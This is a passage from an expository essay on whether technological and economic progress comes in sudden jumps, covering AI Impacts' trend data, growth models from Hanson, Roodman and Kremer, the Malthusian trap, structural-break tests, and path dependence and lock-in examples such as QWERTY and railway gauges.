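Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for removing seeds from cotton, may have put the amount one person could clean in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, but the data are too poor to establish this reliably. American cotton production seems to have been rising just as fast before the gin as after it. Two obscure machines from 1747 and 1788 each appear to have been over a thousand years ahead of trend, but this may only be because nobody recorded the machines in between.

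Several inventions were followed by a lasting change in pace. After the printing press, the number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, jumped and also began to rise faster. Theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but in 1986 physicists found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature. A related ceramic exceeded 90 kelvin the following year. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and the rate increased to 5.7.

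Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. If the link is real, a jump is a sign that faster progress may follow. She presents this as a quick observation that needs checking, and sparse data could create some of the apparent link. Suppose a quantity rises by 2 units a year until someone finds a better method, and by 40 a year afterwards. If the next measurement comes ten years later, it will be 400 units higher, a rise that would have taken 200 years at the old rate. That counts as a jump of 190 years, even though the quantity rose steadily throughout the decade.

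The pyramids are a reason not to expect rapid progress to continue. In about a century, five successive pyramids, starting with Djoser's, raised the record height from about 13 metres to 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### Features and overall performance

AI Impacts also sorted its trends by what they measured. Some measured a feature, which is something desirable but far from the whole purpose of a product, such as the size of a ship. Some measured performance, which comes close to the purpose itself, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day.

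| Kind of trend | Trends | With a jump of over 10 years | With a jump of over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 |

One plausible reason is that an engineer can increase a single feature by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun fired shells at Paris from 75 miles away, and they rose 25 miles into the air on the way. But the shells carried little explosive, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun could hit nothing smaller than a city. Its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun might have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. The *Great Eastern* was similarly impressive in one respect and a failure as a business. Her owners never filled her holds, and they lost money for years before selling her as a cable-laying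 ship. (She then laid the telegraph cable of 1866.)

The pattern is suggestive, but the evidence for it is weak. If jumps were equally likely in both groups, a split at least as lopsided as 13 of 16 against 2 of 6 would still occur by chance about one time in twenty. The evidence is weaker still because the trends are not independent. For example, four of them measure the height of the tallest structures in slightly different ways, so a single pyramid or tower can count several times.

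### How common jumps are

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had separately investigated jumps in ship size, wanted a sample of technologies that nobody had selected for abruptness. He took 50 from a Wikipedia list, read about each one, and judged whether its history contained a jump. He decided that 19 did, 13 might, and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps "big", a rate of 24% across the 50 technologies.

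This method covers technologies for which nobody has good numbers, but it relies on the impressions of one reader, Sempere, who acknowledged that his interest in the subject might lead him to see too many jumps. Fifty technologies is also a small sample. Even if every judgement was correct and the list was random, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 14% to 37%.

Sempere guessed that a third of his big jumps would pass AI Impacts' tests for a large and robust jump. That would be 4 of 50 technologies, which he rounded up to about 10%. Among technologies that had a big jump, the first came an average of 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 if the technology was older. From this he estimated a yearly chance of about 1% for a technology that has a big jump at some point. For AI, he raised the 10% to 30% and the yearly 1% to 2%, without claiming a principled method. One reason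 was that the language model GPT-3 might have been a jump, though commenters objected that it had followed a known trend.

An AI Impacts researcher replied that the guess of one third might be too low. The group had studied eight of the 50 technologies, including seven that Sempere considered likely to have had big jumps, and had found large, robust jumps in three. But the researcher noted that some of the 50, such as robotics, were whole fields. A broad field is likely to contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare in any one technology. Sempere checked this against his data and found that big jumps were equally common in broad and narrow categories, at 24%, although medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad ones.

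Another commenter accepted 24% as the chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but said the question for AI was whether a jump would come around human-level ability, and the chance of that could be 5% or less. The commenter also expected jumps to be rarer in a field that already attracts a lot of effort, because researchers will have found the easy improvements. The commenter doubted some of Sempere's cases too. Petroleum use may have soared, but consumption of anything soars when it replaces something worse, and that need not mean a jump in how well people can heat their homes or travel.

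### Gwern's objection

The essayist Gwern made the more basic objection that, with enough archival work and hindsight, a researcher can find a smooth curve behind almost any upheaval. Coronavirus case numbers followed a smooth line, and a few specialists watched them rise for weeks, but that didn't help anyone else. Gwern proposed asking whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and for the way they made decisions. As an example, he asked whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs or for Tokugawa Japan.

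European ships had improved over centuries, but the Aztecs had seen none of the intermediate ones, so the largest ship they knew went from a canoe to an ocean-going Spanish vessel within a few years. Similarly, the brown tree snake was an ordinary animal in its native range but a catastrophe on Guam.

Sempere answered that he had not been looking for smooth curves. For example, he counted radar as a jump because it progressed so fast, even though it improved through several versions during the Second World War. Radar also met Gwern's test, since German submarines became much less effective after the Allies deployed it. Sempere added that if he had smoothed over some jumps, 24% would be an underestimate. He conceded that parts of the criticism might apply to AI Impacts, which does not count the printing press as a large and robust jump.

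Gwern is right that a smooth curve is little comfort to people who never saw it. But nearly every technology has reached somebody suddenly, so his test would count nearly every technology as a break unless it specified whose experience matters. The two approaches also lead to different precautions. Publishing what specialists know could give other people time to prepare if progress is smooth for the specialists, but they would have no warning to share if it were sudden for them too.

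### Firms, inventions and new fields of use

Scholars of innovation have focused less on the size of technical advances than on their effects on firms. In *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, Tushman and Anderson (1986) distinguished advances that build on established firms' skills from "competence-destroying" advances, which make those skills obsolete. A faster aircraft is of the first kind, because an airline can keep using its routes and crews. They expected the first kind to strengthen the leading firms, and the second to bring in new firms and drive out old ones. Records from airlines, cement makers and minicomputer makers supported these predictions, although the airlines had no competence-destroying advance to test.

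On this view, a small technical step could ruin an industry's leaders and a huge one could strengthen them. But the distinction may be too simple. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access* compares two breaks in the search for cancer drugs and argues that how established firms fare also depends on whether they can get access to the new skills.

In a later study of cement, glass and minicomputers, Anderson and Tushman tracked what followed each breakthrough. Rival designs competed during what they call an era of ferment, and the industry then generally settled on one standard, provided patents did not interfere. The original breakthrough never became the standard. Most of the technical progress they observed took place during the eras of ferment, so the improvements that followed the jumps added up to more than the jumps themselves.

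The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, makes a similar distinction between large and small inventions. His *Punctuated Equilibria and Technological Progress* (1990) borrows the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology, where it means long periods of little change broken by short bursts. Mokyr writes that for much of history innovation was mostly a by-product of ordinary work, but an occasional flash of insight produced a "macroinvention" such as the water mill or the printing press. Microinventions are the many small improvements that make such an invention productive. In his account, they came slowly before about 1750 because people who made iron or dyed cloth did not know why their methods worked and had to proceed by trial and error. As a result, a macroinvention could fail to cause a lasting change in the pace of progress.

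Levinthal (1998), in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, uses the same biological idea but argues that the break usually comes when people apply an existing technology in a new field. A new species can form in a similar way, when part of a population settles in a new habitat. Users in the new field want different things and may have more money to spend, so the technology develops into a new form. That form can then spread to other fields and displace the technologies already there.

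His main example is wireless communication, from Heinrich Hertz's laboratory experiments to the mobile phone. Adner and Levinthal add the internet in *The Emergence of Emerging Technologies* and argue that neither revolution came from an isolated technical breakthrough. The trend data for radio are consistent with this, since AI Impacts thinks radio is unlikely to have caused a jump in message speed. The Atlantic flight of 1919 fits even better, because it used a modified bomber for a journey previously made by ship.

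Levinthal's account fits nuclear weapons badly, because the bomb entered a field that chemical explosives had occupied for centuries, and the leap was in the technology itself. It also fits the ceramic superconductor badly, because the jump came in a laboratory measurement before the material had any new field of use. The account is also based on a few well-known successes, so we can't learn from it how often an ordinary technology enters a new field and changes nothing.

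## Changes in the pace of economic growth

The world produced about twice as much in 2019 as in 2000, while its earliest doublings of output probably took thousands of years. Many historians see two abrupt accelerations, one at the start of farming and one at the Industrial Revolution. Some economists see a single curve that has been steepening since prehistory.

Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence, so estimates of early gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, are mostly estimates of population. Nobody recorded output in 10,000 BCE, for example. In a post for Open Philanthropy, the economist David Roodman puts it at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars by multiplying 4 million people by $400, roughly the cost of staying alive for a year.

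### A sequence of growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) treated two million years of economic output as a sequence of growth modes, each with its own fixed doubling time. He started with a series compiled by the economic historian DeLong (1998) and replaced the oldest population figures with newer estimates based partly on genetics. In his May 2000 revision, he preferred a model with three modes.

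| Mode | Doubling time | Largest part of the economy from | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

An economy's growth can speed up even if none of its sectors grows faster than before. Suppose farming makes up 98% of an economy and grows by 0.5% a year, while industry makes up 2% and grows by 7%. The whole economy grows by 0.6% in the first year, 1.1% after 25 years and 2.6% after 50, solely because industry's share increases. Industry is present long before it noticeably affects total growth, much like an invading species in its lag phase.

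Hanson's preferred model combines an old sector x and a new sector y as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). If a is 1, this is an ordinary sum. A larger a makes the switch to the new sector more sudden, and an a near zero makes it more gradual. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry, so farming took over suddenly and industry gradually. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for factories, and factories improved farming.

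Hanson's model has an average error of 1.7%. The best single accelerating curve he tried had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. But his model has eight adjustable numbers and such a curve has at most three, so some of the model's better fit comes from its extra flexibility.

Hanson also checked what his model would have predicted from data up to 1900. The model put the doubling time of industry at 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data, but dated industry's takeover to about 2060 instead of 2020. It therefore predicted that output would grow 22-fold during the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold. Hanson concluded that the model was better at estimating growth rates than dates.

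If another growth mode arrives and speeds up growth about as much as earlier ones did, output would double every one to three weeks. Hanson thought such a change likely within a century, if faster modes are possible. The estimate rests on three past speed-ups, one of them measured by comparing the growth of human hunters with that of animal brains. He later acknowledged in *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor".

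### A curve that reaches infinity

The rival view needs only one equation:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is population or output, and s and B are constants. Dividing by y gives the growth rate, s·yᴮ. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is positive, the growth rate rises as y increases, which is called hyperbolic growth.

When B is 1, doubling y doubles its growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the following ones take 500, 250, 125 and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into 2,000 years, so y passes every finite number before that date. For any positive B, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, and the times still add up to a finite total. The exact solution is

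y = [sB(T − t)]^(−1/B)

where t is the date and T is the date at which y becomes infinite. The time left is 1 divided by B times the current growth rate. With B at 0.5 and growth of 1% a year, infinity is 200 years away, the figure given in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*.

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) suggests why growth might follow such a curve. A larger population produces more ideas, and any number of people can use each idea at once. Better technology then feeds more people, who have more ideas. Kremer predicted that for most of history population would grow at a rate proportional to its size, and his tests supported this. He also found that among societies with no contact with each other, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change. This finding is useful because it doesn't depend on fitting one curve to the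 whole world.

Hyperbolic growth would reach infinity at a finite date, so it cannot continue until then. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, evidently as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and the rate has since fallen by half.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth. He estimated B at 0.55 for output since 10,000 BCE, compared with Kremer's 1.22 for population. In one of his simulated histories output exploded by 3000 BCE, and in others it had not exploded by 5000 CE. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take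 16 years. He reads this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could speed up greatly or collapse. He does not take the prediction of infinite output literally.

The steady growth is itself a puzzle. American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman shows that if every input to production, including technology, depends on past output, steady growth almost never occurs. Economists usually produce steady growth in their models by assuming that some input grows steadily by itself.

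On a chart with suitable logarithmic axes, the rise of farming and the rise of industry look like small deviations from Roodman's smooth curve. A stricter test is to fit the model only to data from before each date and compare its predictions with actual output. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. If the model were right, three consecutive results above the 90th percentile would occur somewhere among the 14 dates he tested only about 1% of the time. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably did break with the past.

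Both kinds of model overestimate recent growth. A noiseless curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, and Hanson's preferred model implies about 5.5% for 2020. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of only 3.7% a year.

### How much the ancient figures can tell

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced the ancient figures to their sources. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The main datasets also don't confirm each other, because they share a source. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Kremer mostly used a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and the economist Angus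 Maddison drew heavily on the same atlas for everything before 1500. McEvedy and Jones admitted that their early figures were hypothetical, though they wrote that they had not often "just pulled numbers out of the sky."

A modest error in the population estimates could reverse the apparent acceleration in growth. DeLong lists 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, yearly population growth rose from 0.037% before the year 1 to 0.061% after it. If there were really 255 million people in the year 1, 50% more than DeLong lists, growth fell from 0.042% to 0.034%.

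Garfinkel also fitted the hyperbolic equation to population data ending in 1700, before the Industrial Revolution. His range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for exponential growth. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was clearly above zero for most end dates, but largely because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. He puts little faith in either result because the underlying data are so poor.

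Garfinkel thinks it at least as plausible that growth changed once, over a few centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Farming societies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy, few people could read, and organised research hardly existed. He finds it easy to believe that such an economy had a low maximum growth rate. He also notes that countries today grow at very different rates for reasons that have little to do with population, and that growth can surge when an obstacle such as bad government disappears.

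Paul Christiano agreed in the comments that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are very noisy. But he argued that throwing them out removes evidence on both sides, so the answer then depends on which theory was more plausible beforehand. He favours continuous acceleration because it needs fewer parameters, and because three exponentials are a poor fit to the data after 1500, which are more reliable. He was also unimpressed by long lists of differences between farming and industrial economies. He argued that if seven things affect growth and each changes at its own time, growth will change gradually, so a sudden change requires a reason for them to change together.

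Garfinkel replied that the data after 1500 can't settle the question, because a transition lasting several centuries would also look like a curve. Potatoes and maize from the Americas may also have caused a one-off surge in population. He is right, and neither side has good enough early data to prove its case. Christiano is more convincing about farming. He accepts that growth could change abruptly when people begin to grow more food than they find, since only the food they grow can keep increasing.

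Even that change may have been abrupt only in some regions. Archaeologists estimate ancient populations by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, and Garfinkel describes studies that found growth surged in different regions at different times, often when intensive farming began. Like the local shifts in Baltic bays, these regional surges could add up to smooth growth worldwide. Christiano doubts that the method works for people whose way of life was changing, because farmers and foragers leave different kinds of remains.

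### Escaping the Malthusian trap

Kremer's feedback loop makes the population larger without making anyone richer. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) describes the theory behind this, which goes back to Thomas Malthus and holds that before industry, better technology raised incomes only temporarily and eventually led to more people. Suppose land is fixed, so that a village's harvest grows only with the square root of its population. Tools that are 20% better let 100 villagers eat 20% more. More of their children then survive, and the population grows until there are 144 people, each eating as much as a villager did before the tools improved.

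Living standards barely rose for thousands of years despite better technology, a pattern known as the Malthusian trap. They then rose dramatically in less than two centuries. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) identifies both the long stagnation and the rapid rise as facts that have to be explained.

In 2000 the economists Oded Galor and David Weil proposed a theory in which the Malthusian trap eventually disappears. In their theory, technology improves faster when more people are having ideas and those people are better educated. Parents pay for schooling only if technology is changing fast enough to make it worthwhile. Faster change therefore leads to more schooling, which speeds up technology further.

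A toy model with invented numbers shows how this produces a bifurcation. Let g be the percentage by which technology improves in a generation, and let p be the part of g that depends only on population. Nobody pays for schooling if g is 5 or less. Above 5, schooling rises linearly with g until it is complete at g = 10, and complete schooling adds 8 to g in the next generation.

| Contribution of population, p | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
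|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnant state, g | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4.9 | none |
| Watershed, g | none | 8.3 | 6.7 | 5.2 | none |
| Growing state, g | none | 11 | 12 | 12.9 | 13.1 |

When p is 3 or 4, a society without schools stays without them, though one that already had schools could keep them. Slow technical progress raises the population, which raises p. When p reaches 5, the stagnant state meets the watershed and both disappear, as the lake's clear state did at its fold. The lake's nutrients came from outside, but the stagnant economy itself produces the population growth that ends its stagnation.

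With p at 5.1, g rises over eight generations, or about two centuries, through the values 5.1, 5.3, 5.5, 5.9, 6.6, 7.6, 9.3, 12.0 and 13.1. A true bifurcation can therefore be too slow to notice in one lifetime. In the full theory, parents who pay for schooling also choose to have fewer children, so population growth eventually slows and further progress makes people richer instead of more numerous.

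A takeoff can also occur without a bifurcation. Roodman simulated two economies under the same fixed rules. Every input except population started at 0.03107 in the first and 0.03117 in the second. The first stayed poor and the second exploded around 1800, because they started on opposite sides of a threshold.

Galor and Weil built their theory to reproduce stagnation, takeoff and the later fall in birth rates, so its success in doing so is only weak evidence for it. Other theories also have a tipping point. In the historian Robert Allen's account, as Garfinkel summarises it, expanding trade made English wages unusually high, while coal was unusually cheap. Inventing labour-saving machines was therefore profitable in England when it might not have been elsewhere. Industry then produced the skills and research that kept growth going. On this account, a country with as many people and schools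 as England might have stayed poor for lack of cheap coal.

### Testing for a break in a trend

A structural-break test checks whether the rule behind a series changed at some date. A statistician fits one straight line to the whole series, then fits separate lines before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one because they have more numbers to adjust, so the statistician checks whether the errors shrink by more than chance would explain.

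The usual test for a break in growth assumes that the statistician chose the date without looking at the data. If she tests every date and keeps the one with the strongest result, a false alarm becomes more likely. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one is 64%. Results for neighbouring years are not independent, so the real risk is lower, but still well above 5%.

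She can correct for this by simulating thousands of series with no break and searching each for its own best break date. The real series is evidence of a break only if adding one improves the fit more than it does in at least 95% of the simulations. The simulated noise also has to behave like the real noise. Wages can stay high for decades after a plague, for example, and such a drift is easy to mistake for a break.

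Even a clear result rules out only a single straight line. The squares 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36, 49 and 64 lie on a smooth curve, yet two lines fit them much better than one. The squared errors add up to 308 with one line and 18 with two lines split after the fifth number. Hyperbolic growth would also produce a convincing but false break in this way, so a fair test must also compare the two lines with a curve.

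Whether growth seems to have changed pace also depends on the trend assumed between breaks. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity usually rises by equal amounts, not equal percentages, and finds that the amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, also find that equal amounts fit better across countries and periods. If they are right, an economist who expects constant percentage growth will see a slowdown whenever productivity keeps rising by the same amount.

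### England from 1250 to 1870

England has some of the best early records. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) uses them to estimate productivity, which is how much people can produce with given amounts of labour, land and other inputs. The estimates allow for the effect of population on wages, because wages can rise without any gain in productivity. When plague killed a large share of the population, for example, the survivors had more land each and earned more, although their technology was no better.

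"When Did Growth Begin?" estimates that productivity in England did not grow before 1600. It then grew by an average of 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. Productivity takes 350 years to double at 2% per decade, and about 140 at 5%. Both changes are kinks, where the growth rate changes but the level doesn't jump, and neither would have looked dramatic at the time. Growth also began almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, so the political reforms that followed the revolution can't have started it.

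All three versions of the study by Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of growth to 1600, but they differ on how fast growth was and when it accelerated. The 2021 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), put growth at 4% per decade from 1600 to 1810, followed by a rapid acceleration. The 2023 version gave 3% per decade until 1760 and 6% from about 1770. The final version gives 2% per decade for the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, half the 2021 estimate, and again dates the acceleration to about 1810.

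Economic historians have argued for decades about how sudden the Industrial Revolution was. In the 1960s Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British income per person was growing by about 1% a year by the end of the eighteenth century. In 1985 Nicholas Crafts cut this to about a third of one percent, which made the revolution look much more gradual. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that national averages hid radical changes in particular industries and regions. Both descriptions can be true, because a fast-growing industry barely affects national growth while it is small.

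The new productivity estimates support the gradual view of the Industrial Revolution, but they also point to an earlier change in the growth rate that the dispute largely overlooked. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster growth in output to the falling importance of land in production, a cause separate from better technology. A growing population can build more workshops but can't add land, so production that depends less on land can expand more easily as the workforce grows.

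The English evidence also weakens the simplest version of the Malthusian trap, in which population growth quickly erases every gain in wages. Population growth held wages down in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, but Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that this effect was weak enough for wages to stay away from subsistence level for long periods, even before industrialization.

### Doublings without a slower doubling first

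The speed of successive doublings gives a way to compare farming and industry without choosing a break date. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years, n, without first completing a doubling in 4n years or less. (Christiano uses this comparison to define a slow AI takeoff.) The group, which used estimates mostly from DeLong, found two apparent cases:

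| Period | Time to double | Earlier doubling that was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 4000 to 3000 BCE | 1,000 years | one in 4,000 years or less |
| 10,000 to 4000 BCE | 6,000 years | one in 24,000 years or less |

AI Impacts considers the later case clearer because records before 10,000 BCE are sparse. The 300 years after 1300 do not qualify as a third case. Output doubled in that period after failing to double in the 1,200 years just before, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery.

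The Industrial Revolution is not in the table. It sped up growth enormously, but over several doublings, each of which gave some warning of the next. Hanson likewise found that the transition to industry was gradual and the transition to farming was sharp.

The ancient cases are also evidence against a single smooth curve. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes 2ᴮ times as long as the next, which is about 1.5 times with Roodman's B and 2.3 times with Kremer's. Without large random shocks, any doubling in n years on either curve would therefore follow one that took 4n years or less.

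How much this counts against the curve depends on the population figures. Jones lists Kremer's estimates of 3.3 million people in 25,000 BCE, 5 million in 5000 BCE, 7 million in 4000 BCE and 14 million in 3000 BCE. If the population in 3000 BCE were 10 million instead, it would have taken 2,000 years to double from 5 million, but there would still have been no earlier doubling within 8,000 years. The precedent would disappear only if such a doubling had occurred before 5000 BCE, and the figures for that period are little more than guesses.

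## What makes a new state last

Farming seems to have taken over the world economy more abruptly than industry did, but both have lasted. How long a change lasts is a separate question from how suddenly it comes, and history has examples of both lasting and short-lived changes among the sudden and the gradual ones.

| | Lasted | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | The end-Cretaceous extinction | France's revolutionary calendar |
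| **Slow** | The spread of the standard railway gauge | The clearing of New England's forests |

France adopted a calendar with ten-day weeks in 1793, and Napoleon restored the old one in 1806. Settlers in New England cleared much of the region's forest over about two centuries, and trees grew back after many farms failed or their owners moved west. The new forests have younger trees and a different mix of species, so the reversal looks more complete when measured by tree cover alone.

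The railway gauge, the distance between the rails, has outlived the reasons for choosing it. According to Puffert's *Path Dependence*, George Stephenson took his gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from coal tramways near Newcastle and used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Engineers have usually favoured a wider gauge, yet over half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's. None of the original track or rolling stock is still in use, but railways almost never replace all their track and wheels at once, so each new part has to fit the old ones. A new line also benefits from matching its neighbours. The benefit of matching neighbours worked against the French calendar, because the countries around France kept the old one.

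### Pólya's urn

Economists call a process path-dependent if its outcome depends on earlier outcomes as well as on present conditions. The simplest example is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour.

After two draws the urn holds four balls, and one, two or three of them are red with equal probability. Every possible number of red balls remains equally likely after any number of draws. If a thousand people ran the experiment for long enough, their final shares of red would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

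The share of red balls in each urn still settles down, because each draw moves it less as the urn fills. If 7 of 10 balls are red, the next draw moves the red share from 70% to either 72.7% or 63.6%. If 700 of 1,000 are red, it moves the share to 70.03% or 69.93%. The expected change is always zero, so nothing pulls the share back to a half or pushes it towards a monopoly, and chance in the early draws determines where it settles.

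*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) describes what happens when the leading colour's advantage is greater or smaller than proportional to its number of balls. In one version, the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to its number of balls raised to a power β.

| β | Chance of drawing red with 2 red, 1 blue | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
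| 0.5 | 59% | Both colours approach half |
| 1 | 67% | Any share, fixed by early luck |
| 2 | 80% | One colour wins all but a finite number of draws |

If β is above 1, one colour eventually wins every draw. At β = 2, there is a 54% chance that the first colour drawn wins every later draw. If β is below 1, early draws have no lasting effect on the proportions of colours in the urn.

If one colour also has a built-in advantage, it gets only a larger share below the threshold. Above the threshold, the disadvantaged colour can still take over if it is lucky early on, but this luck matters much less if the urn starts with many balls. When the two colours are equally attractive, the chance that the minority colour wins falls exponentially with the number of balls at the start.

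### Competing technologies

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur applied similar reasoning to technologies that improve as more people adopt them. He had set out the model in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*.

Suppose half of all customers prefer technology A and half prefer B. Each customer values their favourite at 10 and the other at 8, and every ten earlier adopters of a technology add 1 to its value. Customers arrive in random order. At first everyone picks their favourite, so each new customer is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Once either technology is more than 20 customers ahead, its popularity outweighs the difference in taste, and everyone chooses it from then on. On average, it takes about 440 customers for one technology to gain that lead.

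One of the two technologies is bound to get that far ahead eventually, but even an observer who knows everyone's tastes can't predict which. The lock-in then deepens as the lead grows. A subsidy of just over 0.1 would bring back the customers who prefer B when A leads by 21, but it would take more than 8 when A leads by 100.

The result depends on a technology becoming more attractive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power instead becomes more expensive as companies run out of good dam sites, and Arthur expected technologies of that kind to share the market. In the model, two such technologies each end up with half the market.

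### The QWERTY dispute

In 1985, the economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the best-known example of path dependence. In his account, the designers of QWERTY arranged the letters partly to stop an early machine from jamming. That machine soon went out of use, but typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought the keyboard that trained typists could use, which led more learners to choose it. The Dvorak keyboard, introduced in the 1930s as a faster alternative, was never widely adopted. Arthur had already called QWERTY "manifestly inefficient" in his working paper, which cited a report that Dvorak was 35% faster.

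Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The most dramatic support for the rival Dvorak layout came from a 1944 US Navy study, which retrained just fourteen typists, according to *The Dvorak Keyboard*. The Navy study reported speed gains of up to 75%, but a 1956 government study failed to confirm its results (Interesting Thing of the Day, *The Dvorak keyboard layout*). Liebowitz and Margolis also objected that the Navy measured its two groups differently. It took the Dvorak typists' starting speed from their first day, but averaged the first four days for typists training on QWERTY, who could have improved during that time.

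Ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite give Dvorak an advantage over QWERTY of at most 2–6%. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, estimated about 10%. Puffert accepts Liebowitz and Margolis's claim that switching would cost more than it gained, but points out that they never addressed David's explanation of how QWERTY became dominant. They suggested that typewriter makers could have taught customers to use other keyboards, but didn't show that any did so at the time. David's explanation therefore remains plausible, though his evidence for it is not conclusive.

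The dispute bears less on whether lock-in happens than on whether a locked-in state must be a bad one. QWERTY could be as good as any alternative and still be locked in, because the difficulty of switching keeps it in place. Arthur's simplest example is an island where cars arrive for the first time. Drivers soon settle on one side of the road, and a driver who later switches sides will be worse off, even if neither side is better.

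### When the worse option wins

Arthur also showed how a whole market could settle on the worse of two technologies. Suppose A is worth 10 to its first adopter and B is worth only 4, but for every ten adopters A gains 1 and B gains 3. The first customer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later customer chooses A too. If everyone had chosen B, every customer after the first 30 would have been better off. After 90 adoptions, B would have been worth 31 to the next customer, while A is worth 19 after the same number.

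Liebowitz and Margolis replied in 1995 that someone who owned B would not let this happen. The owner could sell it at a loss at first and raise the price later. In the example, attracting the first 20 customers would take only about 63 in subsidies, after which B would attract customers without help. If A already had 50 adopters, the subsidies would come to about 200. The argument is strongest when somebody owns the better technology, knows how good it will become and acts early. Nobody owned the idea of a wider railway gauge, for example, and the early builders of local lines did not foresee how much traffic would pass between their lines.

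Liebowitz and Margolis also doubted that an inferior outcome would last if it was worth the cost of fixing. The strongest counterexample in Puffert's survey is Britain's small coal wagons, which remained in use until the mid-twentieth century. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But many collieries owned their wagons, regulations obliged the railways to carry them or pay compensation, and most of the savings would come only after a large share of the old wagons had gone. Replacing the wagons became feasible once the government had nationalised both the railways and the mines. Scott did not work out whether that reform was worth its cost, so the case doesn't quite settle the argument, but it shows that physically replaceable equipment can survive for decades because of who owns it.

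### Removing invaders from islands

In nature, reversing a change can be harder than causing it, an effect called hysteresis. Rocha and colleagues report that forest turns into savanna when rainfall drops below about 1,500 millimetres a year, but savanna turns back into forest only when rainfall rises above about 2,000. People can sometimes test whether the changes caused by an invasive species are reversible by removing the species.

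Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool*, counted 1,550 attempts to eradicate invasive vertebrates on 998 islands, most of them against mammals such as rats, cats and goats. The attempts succeeded 88% of the time. Managers tend to choose islands where they expect to succeed, so that rate may not hold for all invaded islands. Nobody has managed to remove the brown tree snake from Guam.

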